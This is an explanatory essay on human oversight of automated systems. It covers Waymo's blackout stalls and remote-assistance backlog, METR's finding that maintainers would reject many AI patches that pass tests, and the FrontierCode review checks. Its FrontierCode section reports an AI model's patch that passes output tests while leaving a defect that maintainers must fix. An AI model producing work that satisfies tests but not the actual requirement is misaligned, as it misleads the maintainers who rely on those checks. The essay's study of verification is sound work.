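On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that slow replies added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

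City supervisors examined the failure at a hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, while the company said just over 800 of its cars had entered it, so some cars stopped more than once. The count covers stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

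The backup channel became overloaded too. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. One of the supervisors pointed out at the hearing that state law requires an answer within 30 seconds. City crews, who had never agreed to handle these cases, ended up moving cars themselves.

Normal staffing fails in such an event because the requests are no longer independent. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. About 30 cars need help at any given moment, and the number almost never exceeds 50, so 70 workers are more than enough. If a blackout then makes one in four of the 800 cars in one city request help at once, the same workers face 200 requests while still serving other cities. (The percentages are invented.) Years of quiet operation would not reveal this risk, because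 average demand is a poor guide to how many requests a shared cause could produce at once.

The threshold for asking was part of the problem. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young and is now adapting them to its present scale. A slow reply makes a handover less useful, which lowers the confidence needed to proceed without one. That required confidence is very high in driving, since a crash is far worse than a delay, but it should still fall as the queue of requests grows.

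Lowering the certainty a car needs to proceed without asking a human makes it take more risk just when the streets are chaotic. Waymo's main technical fix avoids some of that risk by telling its cars when there is a regional power cut. A dark traffic light is easier to interpret during a known outage, so the car can be more certain without asking anyone.

Waymo could also have reduced the number of requests by withdrawing cars sooner. Its managers told the hearing that they didn't cancel trips immediately because they wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. They eventually suspended the service and ordered the cars to park. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the service resumed a day later. A rule that stops new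 trips into an area as soon as replies slow down would not depend on a forecast of when power will return.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters, because some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Advice to a car stuck behind another robotaxi is useless until somebody deals with the one in front. Smith suspects that companies lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could add to the delays caused by the staff shortage. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure".

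At the hearing, Waymo said it had since created a triage system and trained its hotline staff further. It wouldn't say how many remote workers it has per car or when it would have enough of them to respond faster. Its cars contributed to gridlock again on July 4, 2026, during holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies.

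### Why passing tests is weaker than a maintainer's approval

A maintainer can wait until Monday to review a patch, so software avoids most of these timing problems. The difficulty is knowing which patches need review. Tests take little time and computing power, but a maintainer also has to work with the code for years.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

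The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

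Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke something else, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The stronger tests that Yu and colleagues used could detect only wrong behaviour, but a maintainer can also reject a working patch because it would be hard to maintain. This is why METR's figure is so much higher than the one in five that Yu and colleagues found.

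Human verifiers also need to be treated with caution. Maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, although they rated around 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement seems to concern final details, on which competent reviewers can differ.

METR's agents had only one try at each issue and no chance to respond to criticism, which human authors usually get. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later models may do better. A search that picked at random among test-passing patches like these would have a precision ceiling of about 50% by the maintainers' standard.

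### Turning a maintainer's judgement into checks

One response is to write down what maintainers look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

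Several of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. Another checks that the patch changes only the files it needs to. An AI model reviews qualities such as readability. Whoever writes a task also looks for gaps in its checks by trying to get a deliberately bad solution accepted, and then a good but unusually written one rejected.

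One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would be saved. The maintainer had said this problem must be fixed before the code could be accepted.

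Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what a careful programmer would infer from the request. If the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. These scores give partial credit for quality once a patch has passed the blockers, so 45.5% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches.

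Maintainers' approval doesn't prove that code is correct. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged, and audits often found subtle faults in the originals. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works. FrontierCode lets an AI model adapt tests to superficial differences, such as the name of a function. This reduces false rejects, but the verifier then includes an AI model whose mistakes could let wrong patches through.

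### Which changes wait for a person

Many software projects hold every change for review. On GitHub, the largest site for shared code, a project can block merges into its main code until somebody approves them. It can also list owners for particular folders, so that a change to the payment code needs approval from the payments team. These rules apply whether a person or an AI wrote the change, and however confident the AI is.

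When there are too many patches for people to read them all, the system should hold for human review those that tests can check least or whose mistakes are hardest to undo. A test suite can show that an authorized user can log in, but it can't try every way an unauthorized user might. A website's owner can reverse a bad change to a button in minutes, whereas a change that deletes customer records may be permanent. FrontierCode's checks suggest that edits to unrelated files and new tests that already passed before the fix are also warning signs.

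Leaving the code unchanged is usually a safe default, but the existing code may be dangerous. If fifty patches fail to close a security hole that attackers are already using, waiting for a maintainer leaves users exposed. The team then needs a temporary measure that doesn't require a correct patch, such as switching off the affected feature.

### When the same default fails everywhere

A default that is safe for one case may not be safe for hundreds at once. Other drivers can go around one stopped robotaxi, but several can block a junction. A hospital could have a similar problem, but more slowly. If a system like CoDoC cut the reading workload by 66% and the hospital reduced its staff to match, a fault that sent every scan back to the radiologists would give them about three times the work they were hired to do. The scans could wait, but some patients would be diagnosed later than they should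 be.

In software, a surge of unmerged patches does not directly harm users, but it takes up maintainers' time, and one of the patches may be an urgent fix.

Copies of one system can also share a failure to stop. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The cars ran the same software, so they were no more independent than three answers from one AI judge. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, citing repeated entries into construction zones. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway service in other markets while it reviewed its performance.

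Under the ban, the car abstains before the trip begins, when the only consequence is a slower route. The ban also works if the car fails to detect a construction zone, whereas a request for help depends on the car detecting a problem.

Operators can look for shared failures by running a drill that removes something every copy relies on. For a fleet of cars, this could be the traffic lights or the mobile network, which Smith suggests considering. Without the network, no car could ask for help. A hospital could switch off its AI scoring for a morning. The drill should record how many cases reach people in the first few minutes, how long the last one waits, and what the system does in the meantime.
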